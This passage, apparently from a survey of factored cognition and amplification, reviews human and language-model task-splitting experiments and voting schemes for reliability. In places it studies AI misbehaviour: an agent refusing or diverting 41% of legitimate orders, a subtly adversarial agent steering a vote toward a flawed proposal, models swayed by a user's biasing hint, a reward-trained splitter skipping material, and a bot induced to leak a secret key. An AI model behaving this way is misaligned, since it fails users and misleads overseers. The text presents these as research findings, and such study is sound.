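People who had never read a review could catch some invalid arguments about it. Ought scored each step at the 25th percentile of the judges' ratings, which is fairly sceptical. Nine of the 25 arguments for false claims had a step that scored below 25%, compared with one of the 24 arguments for true claims. The judges did no better than chance at depth 0, so they weren't relying on what they already believed about films.

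The 69% is the most favourable figure, though, because Ought chose the scoring rules after seeing the data. At depth 2, the chosen rule rejected an argument if the lowest rating for any step, or close to the lowest, was below 23%. A rule that used the median rating and a threshold of 75% was right only 55% of the time, and always answering "false" would have been right 51% of the time. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step, and they tended to believe what they read, giving most steps an average rating above 50% even when the claim was false.

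Ought then examined the errors under a rule that required the 25th-percentile judgment of every step to exceed 50%. This rule accepted nine false claims, and in eight of them the judges hadn't noticed that essential evidence was missing. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite China's ban on the film. The supporting claims described the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading. But he was excited about its artistic treatment of history, and none of the evidence showed that he cared about spreading its politics. In Harth's terms, the false item was the last one, the claim that the others imply the conclusion. The rebutting expert couldn't point this out because the rules allowed her only to quote the review, and no quotation states that evidence is missing.

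In other cases, the evidence that would have corrected the judges existed but was too spread out to fit in a rebuttal. Rebuttals were limited to 200 characters, and the relevant context was sometimes scattered over a review of about 5,000. One argument quoted the words "kids" and "brats" to support the claim that a film was about high-school activists, but the full review made clear that the reviewer meant immature adults. In Ought's description of this pattern, a false claim S looked likely given only the quotation q, with P(S | q) above 0.6, but unlikely given the full text t as well, with P(S | q, t) below 0.1.

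The same rule rejected 12 of the 24 true claims. The experts' mistakes in writing claims or choosing evidence contributed to eight of these errors. In six, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. For example, a reviewer may praise a film by describing its scenes warmly for a whole paragraph without ever saying the film is good. The praise is clear to anyone who reads the paragraph, but no short quotation conveys it.

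Some of these problems look fixable. Ought proposed letting experts rebut with claims as well as quotations, training the judges, and making each step simpler, though it hadn't yet tried any of this. Scattered evidence is a more worrying problem, because splitting the task keeps a judge from seeing that evidence together. Ought expected bigger trees to help, and hoped that a tree of depth 5 would eventually be much more reliable than one of depth 2. Its data don't support that hope, since they show no clear difference even between depths 1 and 2, and some of the depth-2 judges saw more text. The claims were also unusually favourable to the method, because Ought's employees wrote both the claims and the arguments for them, with instructions to choose claims that suited a depth-2 tree.

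Ought later turned to forecasting and then to Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models. Language models are far cheaper to organise into large trees than people are.

### Wentworth's case against splitting

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, drew a much more negative conclusion in a deliberately one-sided 2022 post. He argued that real problems don't split in general, and that one important subproblem that can't be split is enough to make the scheme fail, since workers who can do only 99 of a task's hundred necessary parts can't complete the task. Likely candidates for such subproblems include judging whether a translated sentence sounds natural and inventing an algorithm such as Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks.

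Wentworth relied heavily on experience with human organisations, which already split large problems among many people and often do it badly. Wei Dai, a computer scientist and frequent critic of amplification, asked why that experience should apply to a tree of copies of one person. Economists usually attribute waste in organisations to members wanting different things, such as more credit or a bigger budget. Copies of one person would have the same goals, and in the ideal case their labour would be free.

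Wentworth replied that organisations would struggle even if everyone wanted the same thing, because it is hard to work out who knows what and which part of the work caused a bad result. He had worked at startups of about 20 people where hardly anyone tried to take undue credit, but they still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Another participant in the discussion described a shared house during the COVID-19 pandemic. The housemates trusted one another but spent hours each week negotiating rules about risk, until they agreed that each person would pay the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection they ran. The price replaced most of the negotiation because each person could see from it how much a risk mattered to the others. Dai accepted that getting this kind of information takes a great deal of work, but a tree with unlimited labour could do it.

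Defenders of factored cognition also replied that ten minutes is very little time, and that a worker with a day could handle many problems that defeated the relay players. They added that a tree of 10³⁰ workers might succeed where a hundred volunteers fail, and that workers could learn to split problems well, with perhaps 90% or even 99% of the tree's effort going into planning, checking and training instead of the problem itself. Wentworth answered that the tree would have to do all this planning and checking too, and that designing it well looked about as hard as making AI safe. Someone at the top would also have to know that the effort was needed and how to use it.

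The reply about time limits weakens the relay as evidence, but it doesn't show that hard problems can be split. More workers can find a split that is hard to spot, but only if one exists. Training probably helps most with familiar kinds of problem, because people can learn from earlier attempts which splits work.

Every tree contains some work that can't be split, since somebody has to read the answers and decide what they add up to. However, Wentworth's conclusion holds only if some of that work also can't be avoided by another route and is too big for one worker. A builder can therefore make many tasks feasible by giving workers more time and more to read, but then an overseer can inspect less of what each worker thinks, and the worker becomes easier to mislead. It may be more useful to ask how much time and reading a worker needs before important problems can be split than whether they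 can be split at all. We can't tell from these experiments, since none systematically varied the time per worker.

### Skills that split unevenly

Even if most tasks split well, some may split much better than others. Dai worried that amplification could therefore make a system better at developing weapons than at helping people cooperate. A weapons designer can often divide the work into components with measurable requirements, such as range, weight and cost, and test each separately. Negotiating a treaty to control the weapon requires judging whether the other side is sincere, what each side would consider fair, and how a concession on one point will affect trust on another. These judgements depend on one another, and nobody can test most of them in advance.

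A system with this imbalance could be corrigible, in Christiano's sense of keeping people informed and in control, and still leave them worse off. Suppose it answers every question honestly and as well as it can. Several governments ask it for better weapons and get them within a year, but when they ask how to avoid using them, the advice is no better than a diplomat could give. No part of the system has turned against anyone, and testing each worker's intentions would reveal no problem. People could decline to ask for weapons, but that would require them to cooperate, which the system is bad at helping them do.

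The film-review experiment gives this worry some indirect support. Judges had trouble with irony, tone and the overall effect of a paragraph, and someone trying to tell whether a negotiator is sincere relies on much the same cues. In the relay, by contrast, participants could easily hand over self-contained code, such as a test for prime numbers. But the experiments did not test weapons design or negotiation, and the film-review judges could see only a few hundred characters at a time.

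Other ways of building AI have a similar and possibly worse imbalance. Training on outcomes works best where success is quick and easy to measure, which also favours engineering over diplomacy. Ought took up factored cognition largely to correct this, so that AI could help with open-ended questions such as which climate policies would work. Dai's worry therefore counts against factored cognition only to the extent that splitting favours dangerous skills more than the alternatives do. Builders could check this by measuring how much amplification improves each skill separately, because an average over many tasks would not show that a system had become much better at attacking but hardly any better at reaching agreement.

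## Splitting tasks with language models

One of Ought's trees of human judges ran for more than two months without producing an answer. With language models, researchers can run a tree of that size in minutes, then rerun it with the task split differently. They can also give the same model the whole task and compare the results to measure how much splitting helps or hurts.

### Five puzzles and a program that split them

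Christiano and colleagues ran the first test of the full training loop in 2018, without a human expert or a ready-made language model. A small neural network, X, learned to solve five puzzles: shuffling 64 items, evaluating a variable defined through a chain of other variables, adding up a function over all inputs that fit a pattern, measuring the distance between two points in a graph, and finding the label belonging to a cluster of connected points.

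Four processes ran at once:

1. The expert H answered some questions with X's help, and the system recorded every subquestion, reply and final answer.
2. A second network, H′, learned from these records to predict what H would ask and how H would combine the replies.
3. H′ took H's place and answered many more questions with X's help.
4. X learned to give the same answers directly.

H′ only had to learn how to split questions and combine replies, which is easier than solving the puzzles. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to H, depending on the puzzle, whereas a network trained on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. X learned almost as quickly as that network but used about twice as much computation per question.

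Some splits didn't make the question smaller. To find the first step on the route from x to y, H asked X for a suggestion and got a second one either from X or by picking a random neighbour of x. If both were possible steps, H asked X how far each was from y and kept the closer one. So a reasoner can sometimes improve an answer by comparing two guesses, even when the problem can't be divided into smaller ones.

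Because H was a fixed program, the experiment did not test whether a person or a model can split open-ended questions. The puzzles also made it easy to choose X's training questions. X has to practise on every kind of subquestion that will come up, and in the shuffling puzzle these look just like the original question. In a drug review, "Is the drug safe?" could lead to a subquestion as different as "What reason for leaving is given on page 212?", so the system's designer would have to work out which questions to train on.

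### Books, trial reports and quiz questions

OpenAI applied a fixed split to real text in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu et al., 2021). Wu and colleagues trained GPT-3 to summarise short sections of a book, then to summarise those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. They describe this as iterated amplification with a fixed split, trained from the bottom level upwards. People provided the feedback, and models trained on the lower levels helped them label data for the higher ones, so they didn't have to read everything. Splitting by position can lose details that only become important later. A worker who summarises chapter 3 can't know that a servant mentioned there turns out to be the murderer in chapter 30, and if she leaves him out, workers at higher levels can't put him back.

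In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues at Ought (2023) had developers write the splits for tasks like the drug regulator's. One task was to read a paper on a clinical trial and say whether the trial used a placebo and, if so, what it was. A developer ran a split on papers for which she already had the correct answers, looked through a record of every step to find the one that failed, rewrote that step and ran the split again.

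The starting method picked the most relevant paragraph and answered from it. For 71% of 48 trials, it was right about whether there was a placebo, and for 25% of 20 trials, it described the placebo correctly. The final split decided whether there was a placebo by asking about every paragraph separately and combining the replies, which raised the first score to 98%. It described the placebo by ranking the paragraphs by relevance and writing one answer from the top few, which raised the second score to 65%. Improving the split also raised accuracy from 53% to 70% on whether patients had kept to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% on questions about language-processing papers.

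Splitting helped here mainly because the models of the time used long texts poorly. The developers also didn't fully understand their own split. They had added a branch that examined each group of patients in turn, because they reasoned that way themselves. The records showed that this branch contributed almost nothing, because whenever it found a likely placebo, it then classified the matter as unclear. A crude search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" also reached 94% on the first question, though only 10% on the description. Because the developers always had the correct answers, the study doesn't show how well they would have found a bad step without them.

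*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen et al., 2023), a study from Anthropic, measured how splitting a question affects faithfulness. It gave a model 1,200 multiple-choice questions under three conditions. In the first, the model wrote an ordinary chain of thought. In the second, it wrote subquestions and answered them in the same text. In the third, called factored decomposition, it answered each subquestion in a fresh context that didn't contain the original question, then used the replies to choose a final answer.

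| Method | Accuracy | Answers that changed after an error in the reasoning | Accuracy lost when the prompt contained a bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 11.3 points |
| Subquestions in one text | 85.6% | 28.7% | 16.0 points |
| Subquestions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | 3.6 points |

The researchers planted mistakes in the reasoning to see whether the answer depended on it, and added biasing features, such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer, to see whether they swayed the model. They did not inspect the steps one by one. Answering subquestions in separate contexts was 4.2 points less accurate than a chain of thought but did best on both tests. The isolation seems to have protected against bias, since writing subquestions in one text did not. A model that answers a subquestion without seeing the user's opinion can't adjust its answer to match, but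 the model that writes the subquestions does see that opinion and can pass the bias on through its wording.

Easy subtasks may make each worker's private notes uninformative. Even if they do, these results suggest that the replies workers send each other influence the final answer more than a single model's chain of thought does. Here an overseer traded a few points of accuracy for reasoning more worth reading.

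### Models that call themselves

Since 2025, researchers have let models split tasks by writing computer programs. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system that stores a long text as a variable in a programming environment. The top model starts with only the text's length, its opening and instructions for accessing parts of it. For the 600-page drug report, it might write a program that cuts the text into pages, calls a model on each page to check whether the page records a patient leaving early, stores the replies and counts them. The top model sees a shortened printout of the results and can then write another program. A few lines of code can start a thousand calls, so the model doesn't have to write out each subquestion.

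Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 as the main model and let it call the smaller GPT-5-mini. The system correctly answered 91.3% of questions that required combining facts from a set of 1,000 documents, which were too long for GPT-5 alone at up to 11 million tokens (words or pieces of words). But most of the gain came from keeping the text outside the model. A version that could write programs but couldn't call other models scored 88.0%, and a commercial-style coding agent that kept the documents in a file scored 94.0%. These questions mostly require finding a few relevant documents, which a good search can do.

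The calls mattered much more on a task that required comparing nearly every pair of entries in a text of 32,000 tokens. GPT-5 could read the whole text at once, yet it scored 0.1 out of 100. The score rose to 43.9 when it wrote programs without calls, to 58.0 with one level of calls and to 76.0 with three levels. This is better evidence for deep trees than anything Ought got from human judges, though the task was artificial and had only 20 queries.

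Depth hurt performance when the top model was weaker. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, scored 66 on questions about large bodies of code when it couldn't call other models, and 44 with three levels of calls. It often wrote programs with syntax errors, and the models it called made the same kind of error when they wrote programs. Deep trees therefore need workers that are already good at splitting tasks, since adding levels won't necessarily make up for weak ones.

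Zhang and colleagues used a test of long reasoning to compare GPT-5.2's own way of splitting problems with human advice. Each problem in the test consists of many smaller problems that depend on one another. The researchers gave the problems to GPT-5.2 alone, to GPT-5.2 with programs and calls, and to GPT-5.2 with programs, calls and hints on how to split them.

| Subject | Model alone | Model's own split | Own split with human hints |
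|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0% | 5.6% | 32.0% |
| Chemistry | 37.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| Computer science | 40.4% | 11.0% | 46.0% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Chess | 36.6% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| All | 38.7% | 50.6% | 65.6% |

The average doesn't show how much worse the model did in mathematics and computer science when it split problems itself than when it didn't split them at all. With hints, splitting beat not splitting in every subject, so good splits existed and the model had failed to find them. Harth had predicted this difficulty for trees of people, who may never think of the question that makes a problem easy.

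In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), a model can open a fresh context for a subtask and receive back only the answer. The paper proves that if each context has room for S(n) tokens on a problem of size n, such a model can solve any problem that takes up to exp(O(S(n))) steps of computation. A model with a single context would need an exponentially longer one. The proof shows that suitable calls exist, but a trained model may not make them. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies training and finds that learned recursion carries over to new domains. In both designs, a finished subtask's reasoning disappears from the remaining contexts, so an overseer who wants to read it has to keep a separate record.

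### One agent against a team

Many products now split work among agents, models that act over many steps and use tools such as search engines or databases. Teams of agents often use far more computation than a single agent, so a fair comparison has to limit the computation of both. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across nine models and six sets of tasks, matching the amount of reasoning. The centralised team, in which a coordinator gives out subtasks and combines the results, was the closest to a factored-cognition tree. In the second kind of team, agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs. In the third, agents debated with one another, and in the fourth, they had both a coordinator and direct contact.

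| Type of task | Single agent's success | Change with a team, worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Work at a computer's command line | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

(The changes are relative, so the best team raised success in financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%.)

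Financial analysis was easy to divide because one agent could study news and regulation, another the company's filings and a third its operations, without waiting for each other's results. In the computer game Minecraft, a single agent can build a wall in three moves by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, asked a second to check supplies that everyone could already see, and left the only necessary work to a third. Each step in a task like this depends on the state left by the previous one, so the agents spent their limited reasoning on messages to each other.

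Kim and colleagues also proposed a rule of thumb that teams help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time and tend to hurt above that. If this rule held generally, amplification would stop improving the model once it became strong, because the training loop depends on the combined system being better than the model it is built from.

The evidence for a law is weak, however. The effect lost its statistical significance when Kim and colleagues allowed for having only six sets of tasks. There is also a trap in comparing a team's gain with the single agent's score, which Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, work out. An agent that happens to be lucky gets a higher score, and by the same luck the team's gain over it looks smaller. If β is the true effect of ability on the gain, and λ is the share of the variation in scores that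 reflects real ability, the slope a researcher measures approaches

λβ − (1 − λ).

With λ = 0.8 and no true effect, the measured slope would be −0.2. To avoid this bias, Yang and Shi measured a model's ability and the gain on different sets of tasks. They got a slope of −0.41, but the 95% interval ran from −1.51 to 0.68, so the result doesn't establish whether there is a true effect.

Their main result, that a team of agents did worse than a single agent, was much clearer. It came from about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. In the team, one agent planned and spoke to the customer, another operated the database and a third advised on company policy. The team did worse in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and business that passed their technical checks, and tied in the other. Its average loss across 12 of the 13 was 28 percentage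 points. Two of the 13 were clearly below the 45% line, where the rule predicts that a team will help, but the team still lost by 13 and 22 points.

Someone building a system with amplification could reply that the limit on computation makes these comparisons unfair, since even an inefficient team is useful for training if it does better than one model. This answers part of the case against teams, because Kim and colleagues allowed an average of about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, which leaves each team member very little. But when Yang and Shi removed the limit in three of the combinations, the team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens, so inefficiency was not its only problem.

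Yang and Shi also cite a theoretical result by Tran and Kiela that, for a fixed amount of thinking, one agent that makes perfect use of everything it has read is at least as efficient as any team. Actual models make imperfect use of long texts, as GPT-5 did on the pairs of entries. Splitting is most likely to help when a model handles long texts poorly and the parts can be understood separately, and it does worst when the model could have considered everything relevant at once.

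### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues reported that separate agents amplify errors 17.2 times and a centralised team only 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the number of wrong answers. Across all the tasks, a single agent failed 53.4% of the time on average, separate agents 63.0% and centralised teams 53.7%, so separate agents failed about 1.2 times as often as a single agent. The amplification figure on its own also did not significantly predict success once the analysis included other features of the team.

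The types of error are more informative. Single agents left out an earlier fact that they needed in roughly 16–25% of cases. A coordinator that gathered all the agents' findings reduced this to 8.3%, while separate agents stayed at 24.1%. Nobody compared the separate agents' answers or took a vote, so their results aren't evidence against voting. Teams with both a coordinator and direct contact between members made a new kind of error, misunderstanding each other or clashing over who was doing what in 12.4% of cases. They also accumulated more rounding and unit errors than single agents. A coordinator that reads all the results can catch omissions, but every extra channel between agents adds another chance to misunderstand a message.

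The customer-service team shows how this happens. The planner never saw the exact definitions of the database tools, which only the database agent had. Of 2,744 orders to change a record, the database agent carried out 25% exactly as written, although Yang and Shi had planned to require 90%. Another 13% named a tool that didn't exist, 19% used the wrong names for the details, and the agent refused or diverted 41%. In a small trial, letting the planner see the definitions raised the share carried out exactly to 72%, but they didn't repeat the main experiment with this change. Their results may therefore apply more to teams that withhold such information than to teams in general. Factored cognition does withhold information from workers, though, so a builder has to expect such failures and check for them.

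The policy adviser didn't measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database either. The team mostly replaced other failures with running out of its token allowance or doing nothing. That wouldn't help a regulator who might accept more inaction in exchange for fewer wrong actions.

Errors can also arise when every reply is correct. Reppert and colleagues cite work by Press and colleagues in which a model that had answered all of a question's subquestions correctly still got the original question wrong about 40% of the time. The model failed at combining the subanswers into a conclusion, the step that had also given Ought's human judges the most trouble. The models in that work are now old and the figure has probably fallen, but a builder who tests only whether workers answer their own questions correctly would miss such failures.

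### Who chooses the split

If people write the split, reviewers can study it once and know the structure behind every later answer. Before anyone relies on the split, they can object that it never asks about the liver. What happens inside each call remains unexplained, but this approach comes closer than the alternatives to endorsing a method with full understanding. It is laborious, since the split for placebos doesn't tell a developer how to forecast the effects of a climate policy. The idle branch in Ought's split also shows that people can misjudge what their own design does, so they need records of how it runs.

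When the model chooses how to split the task, a reviewer faces a new program for every question. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the reviewer can at least read that program. If it searches the drug report for "liver" and never opens the pages that say "hepatic", she may notice the gap quickly. This risk is realistic, because models that couldn't make calls fell back on keywords in this way. But a builder who runs thousands of questions a day would have to give most of the reading to other models, and would then need a reason to trust them.

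When a model is trained by reward to split tasks, nobody even has to approve of the split. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters to find and reproduce passages, rewarding it only for correct results. It trained on texts of 64,000 tokens and then handled harder versions of the task with a million tokens. But if none of the reports used in training had anything important in the appendix, a program that skips appendices would earn full reward. Reviewers could still read that program, but they couldn't tell from the code whether the model had a good reason for skipping the appendix or had merely never been penalized for it. This applies outcome supervision to the choice of questions, the part of the reasoning that endorsed steps were supposed to keep under human control.

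Imitation may offer a compromise. H′ learned to split puzzles by copying H, and a builder could similarly train a model on splits that careful people have written and approved. This might take a manageable number of examples. Zhang and colleagues improved a model with 8 billion parameters by a median of 28% using only 1,000 recordings of a larger model working on unrelated tasks. Because those recordings came from a model, they show that a style of splitting can transfer, but not that people endorsed that style. Reviewers would know which method the model was supposed to follow, and could concentrate on checking whether it still did so on questions unlike the examples.

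On the mathematics and computer-science problems, human hints improved on the model's own splits, so a builder did not have to give up understanding to get better performance. But the people who gave those hints could see how the problems were structured. They could not do this for a question that no person knows how to approach, which is where a builder is most tempted to select splits by reward.

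## Reducing random errors by voting and cross-checking

Splitting a task makes each question easier, but it also creates more answers that can be wrong. Suppose each of the 1,111 workers reviewing the drug-trial report errs with probability ε = 0.1%, independently of the others, and a single wrong answer spoils the review. The review succeeds only if every worker is right, so it fails with probability

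1 − (1 − ε)¹¹¹¹ = 1 − 0.999¹¹¹¹ ≈ 67%.

Engineers who need reliable results from unreliable parts often run a computation three times and take the majority answer. If three independent workers answer each question, the majority is wrong when exactly two of them err, which has probability 3ε²(1 − ε), or when all three do, which has probability ε³. The error per question is therefore

3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³.

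For ε = 0.001 this is about 3 in a million. Over 1,111 questions, the chance of failure falls to about 0.3%, for three times the work. The chance of failure falls exponentially with the number of voters, whereas enlarging the model tends to reduce errors only as a power of the extra computation.

All this depends on the workers erring independently. Suppose instead that all three workers share a tenth of their errors, perhaps because some of the forms are ambiguous. Then all three err together with probability 0.0001, and otherwise each errs separately with probability of about 0.0009. The error per question is about

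0.0001 + 3 × 0.0009² ≈ 0.000102,

and the review fails 1 − (1 − 0.000102)¹¹¹¹ ≈ 11% of the time. Nearly all of this comes from the shared errors, so even a hundred workers per question would only bring it down to 10.5%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) gives a general formula for such cases. If m models fail together with probability π, and otherwise each fails independently with probability α, the chance that all of them fail is

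β(m) = π + (1 − π)αᵐ.

As m grows, the second term vanishes and π remains.

These figures are too pessimistic in that a worker higher up may notice a wrong answer, and two workers who err differently produce no majority, which at least reveals a problem. But they may also be too optimistic, because one error can cause the next. In long single-agent tasks, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that a wrong step made the next step roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong, although agents writing software often recovered because feedback exposed their mistakes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) treats the independence of errors as a useful baseline for such tasks rather than a confirmed law.

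### Three agents and a vote

Christiano proposed a version of redundant computing for reasoners in 2016, under the name reliability amplification. He imagined drawing an agent at random. With probability 1 − ε it behaves well on every input, and with probability ε it is an adversary. The aim is to combine several such agents into a system that is bad with a much smaller probability. His procedure for a single decision is:

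1. Draw three agents.
2. Let them talk for a while, then have each propose an action.
3. Have each agent approve as many of the three proposals as it likes.
4. Choose at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

The last two steps are approval voting, one of seven decision rules for groups of language models compared in *Voting or Consensus?* (2025).

The probability that at least two of the three agents are bad is only about 3ε², so the main risk is a single bad agent, which has a probability of about 3ε. If the system then picked a proposal at random, it would pick the bad one a third of the time, and the failure rate would be ε again. Any improvement therefore depends on the two good agents recognising good proposals better than chance. If they reduced the bad agent's success from one time in three to one in ten, the failure rate would fall to about 0.3ε. Repeating the procedure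 with groups of groups would reduce it further. Five rounds would take it from 0.1% to roughly 0.0002%, but would require 3⁵ = 243 agents.

Letting agents talk before they vote may help or hurt. In tests on legal reasoning, *L-MAD* (2026) found that models with over 30 billion parameters generally did better when they had to negotiate a shared answer than when they voted. Models with about 8 billion parameters did better when they reasoned separately and voted at the end, because in discussion they tended to adopt the first or dominant line of argument even when it was wrong.

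Voting is easier in ordinary redundant computing, where correct computations all give the same result, than among reasoners, who may have many good answers to choose from. Christiano's example is a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each agent picks among the 100 at random. If agents with good answers can't recognise one another's answers as good, no vote can reduce the error below 1%. The worker at the top of the drug review has a similar problem, because there are many sensible ways to divide the question of safety into ten subquestions, and three careful workers would probably write three different lists.

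Agents that take a series of actions also need a shared plan. Suppose one worker wants to investigate the drug's safety organ by organ, another clinic by clinic, and a third by comparing patients who left with those who stayed. If the group votes for the first worker's opening question, only that worker knows what to ask next, and the other two can't take over if she fails. Christiano answered that the agents would have to develop a common plan that any of them could continue. It would also be enough for each pair to share a plan, provided the third agent could judge between the two if they later disagreed.

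A bad agent is harder still to deal with if it is much cleverer than the others. Suppose A and B are good and approve each other's proposals as well as their own, while C is bad. A's and B's proposals then have two approvals each, and C's has only one. C's proposal can't win, but C can break the tie between the other two by approving A's. If A's proposal has a subtle flaw that only C can see, C can make the group adopt the flawed proposal. In the worst case, one bad agent among three always gets its way, and the failure rate rises from ε to about 3ε. The drug review would then fail about 96% of the time, compared with 67% without any voting. Christiano therefore assumed that the agents' abilities are roughly balanced.

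Small questions avoid much of this trouble. A worker who reports the reason recorded on page 212 has one right answer to find and no plan to carry out, so copies of that worker can vote. Voting should therefore protect the thousand workers at the bottom of the tree better than the 111 above them, who choose questions and weigh replies. If voting removed every error at the bottom and none higher up, the review would still fail about 10.5% of the time.

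Christiano's model also treats an agent's failures as random and independent of the question. A reader of the proposal pointed out that if some questions make an agent likely to fail, the scheme makes failure on them even more likely. When each voter is wrong with probability 60%, the formula above shows that the majority is wrong 65% of the time. Such questions need a different defence, security amplification.

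### When the repairs cost more than they gain

Agents that spend time proposing, criticising and voting have less time to work on the question itself. Christiano therefore asked whether a builder could make a system both more capable and more reliable by alternating the two kinds of amplification. Let an ordinary round of amplification raise capability by Δ′ and multiply the failure rate by R′. Let a round of reliability amplification divide the failure rate by R and lower capability by Δ. Because these factors multiply, undoing the damage from one ordinary round takes log R′ / log R reliability rounds, which cost Δ × log R′ / log R in capability. The system makes net progress if this is less than Δ′, or equivalently if

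Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

A person who makes ten calls to a model forms a group of 11, so R′ is about 11 if any member's failure spoils the result. If one reliability round divides the failure rate by 3, restoring the original rate takes log 11 / log 3 ≈ 2.2 rounds. If the ordinary round raises capability by 5 units on some scale and each reliability round lowers it by 1 unit, the system ends up 2.8 units ahead. If each reliability round lowers it by 3 units, the system ends up about 1.5 units behind.

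In the best case, voting reduces the failure rate from ε to around ε². The condition is then easy to meet once ε is small enough, because R is very large and one vote offsets the increase in failure rate from many ordinary rounds. Christiano thought the condition was quite plausible in general but by no means certain.

Shared errors make this condition much harder to meet. If all the voters share a tenth of their errors, the first vote divides the failure rate by at most ten. Almost all the remaining errors are then shared, and a second vote among workers of the same kind can't remove them, so R is close to 1 and log R is close to 0. As log R approaches 0, the right-hand side grows without limit, and no gain in capability is enough. Each ordinary round would keep multiplying the shared errors, and nothing would reduce them.

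A builder needs reliability amplification most when each new model imitates the group, because the model can also learn the group's occasional failures. These failures matter less when the model learns from the group's approval as a reward. If rewards range from 0 to 1, an overseer who fails 1% of the time changes the average reward by only about 0.01, which shouldn't make a terrible action look attractive. But training never optimises perfectly, and the remaining failures could still build up over the rounds.

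### A million moves without a mistake

Voting at every step has worked on a very long task. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Reasoning models that write out the whole solution usually succeed with up to five or six disks, but fail almost completely with more. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to solve the puzzle with 20 disks. This takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and the system made all of them correctly.

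Each call to the model handled one move. It received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned the next move and the new position. The system kept asking until one answer was k = 3 votes ahead of every other. If a voter gives the right answer with probability p and one particular wrong answer otherwise, the right answer wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

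With one error per thousand calls, a lead of three gives about one wrong decision per billion steps, so the full run would succeed about 99.9% of the time, compared with about 35% for a lead of two. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, which keeps very long tasks practical.

Small steps are essential here because they keep the answers short enough to compare, even though splitting the task creates more chances to err. At the same error rate, a call that had to write 10,000 moves would get them all right about once in 22,000 attempts, and two such long answers would hardly ever match in a vote.

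Meyerson and colleagues also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because they took either as a sign that the model had become confused. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. They were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but discarding suspect answers reduced the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong. There had been more such steps than independent errors would produce.

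One step needed 18 votes. In the published examples of wrong answers, the model mistook the bottom disk of a stack for the top one and put disk 13 on a peg where disk 2 was on top. Two wrong answers made this same illegal move but described the resulting stack differently, so the system counted them as separate candidates. The right answer won, though it might have won less easily if the wrong answers had been identical.

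The puzzle suits the method unusually well. Each step has only one right answer under the given strategy, so a program can compare votes character by character. The position of the disks tells the next worker everything it needs, and the workers don't have to agree on a plan because the prompt gives them the strategy. The researchers also knew the correct moves in advance, so they could measure the model's error rate and choose k before the full run. They describe the result as a test of carrying out a plan rather than finding one.

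In a small follow-up, the same model chose how to split multiplication problems and voted on the splits. With enough votes, it solved all the problems with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is closer to what factored cognition needs, but multiplication also has a single right answer and well-known ways to divide it up.

### One writer and several checkers

Voters don't have to produce the same answer if they can judge someone else's. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, have one model write an answer and n checkers approve or reject it separately. If fewer than k approve, the writer tries again. Let b be the share of bad answers the writer produces, and let a checker approve good answers with probability g and bad ones with probability h. An answer that each checker approves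 with probability a passes with probability

P(a) = Σᵢ₌ₖⁿ C(n, i) aⁱ(1 − a)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

and the share of bad answers among those that pass is

bP(h) / [bP(h) + (1 − b)P(g)].

In the first test, GPT-4o-mini solved a math problem, and then a scripted user insisted on a wrong answer. The model gave a wrong answer in 62 of 100 trials. Checkers running on the same model approved 73% of the right answers and 21% of the wrong ones. With six checkers, the share of wrong answers fell to 15.6%, at 6.6 times the cost of a single answer. In the second test, an attacker tried to make a customer-service bot reveal a secret key. The bot revealed it in 22% of trials without checkers and 3.2% with them.

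The formula had predicted 15.5% and 2.2%. Watts and Sokol state that they required four approvals out of six, but the formula gives these predictions only for a threshold of three, so the trials probably used three. With a threshold of four, the formula would have predicted about 3.7% in the first test. A second estimate, which allowed for some bad answers being more convincing than others, predicted 17.2% and 4.2%.

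This scheme can handle Christiano's 99 good answers because the checkers never have to agree on which good answer is best. With a threshold of three out of six, checkers as accurate as those in the first test would reduce the share of bad answers from 1% to about 0.11%. The scheme could also work for the top of the drug review, where checkers might recognise a sensible list of ten questions even though each would have written a different one.

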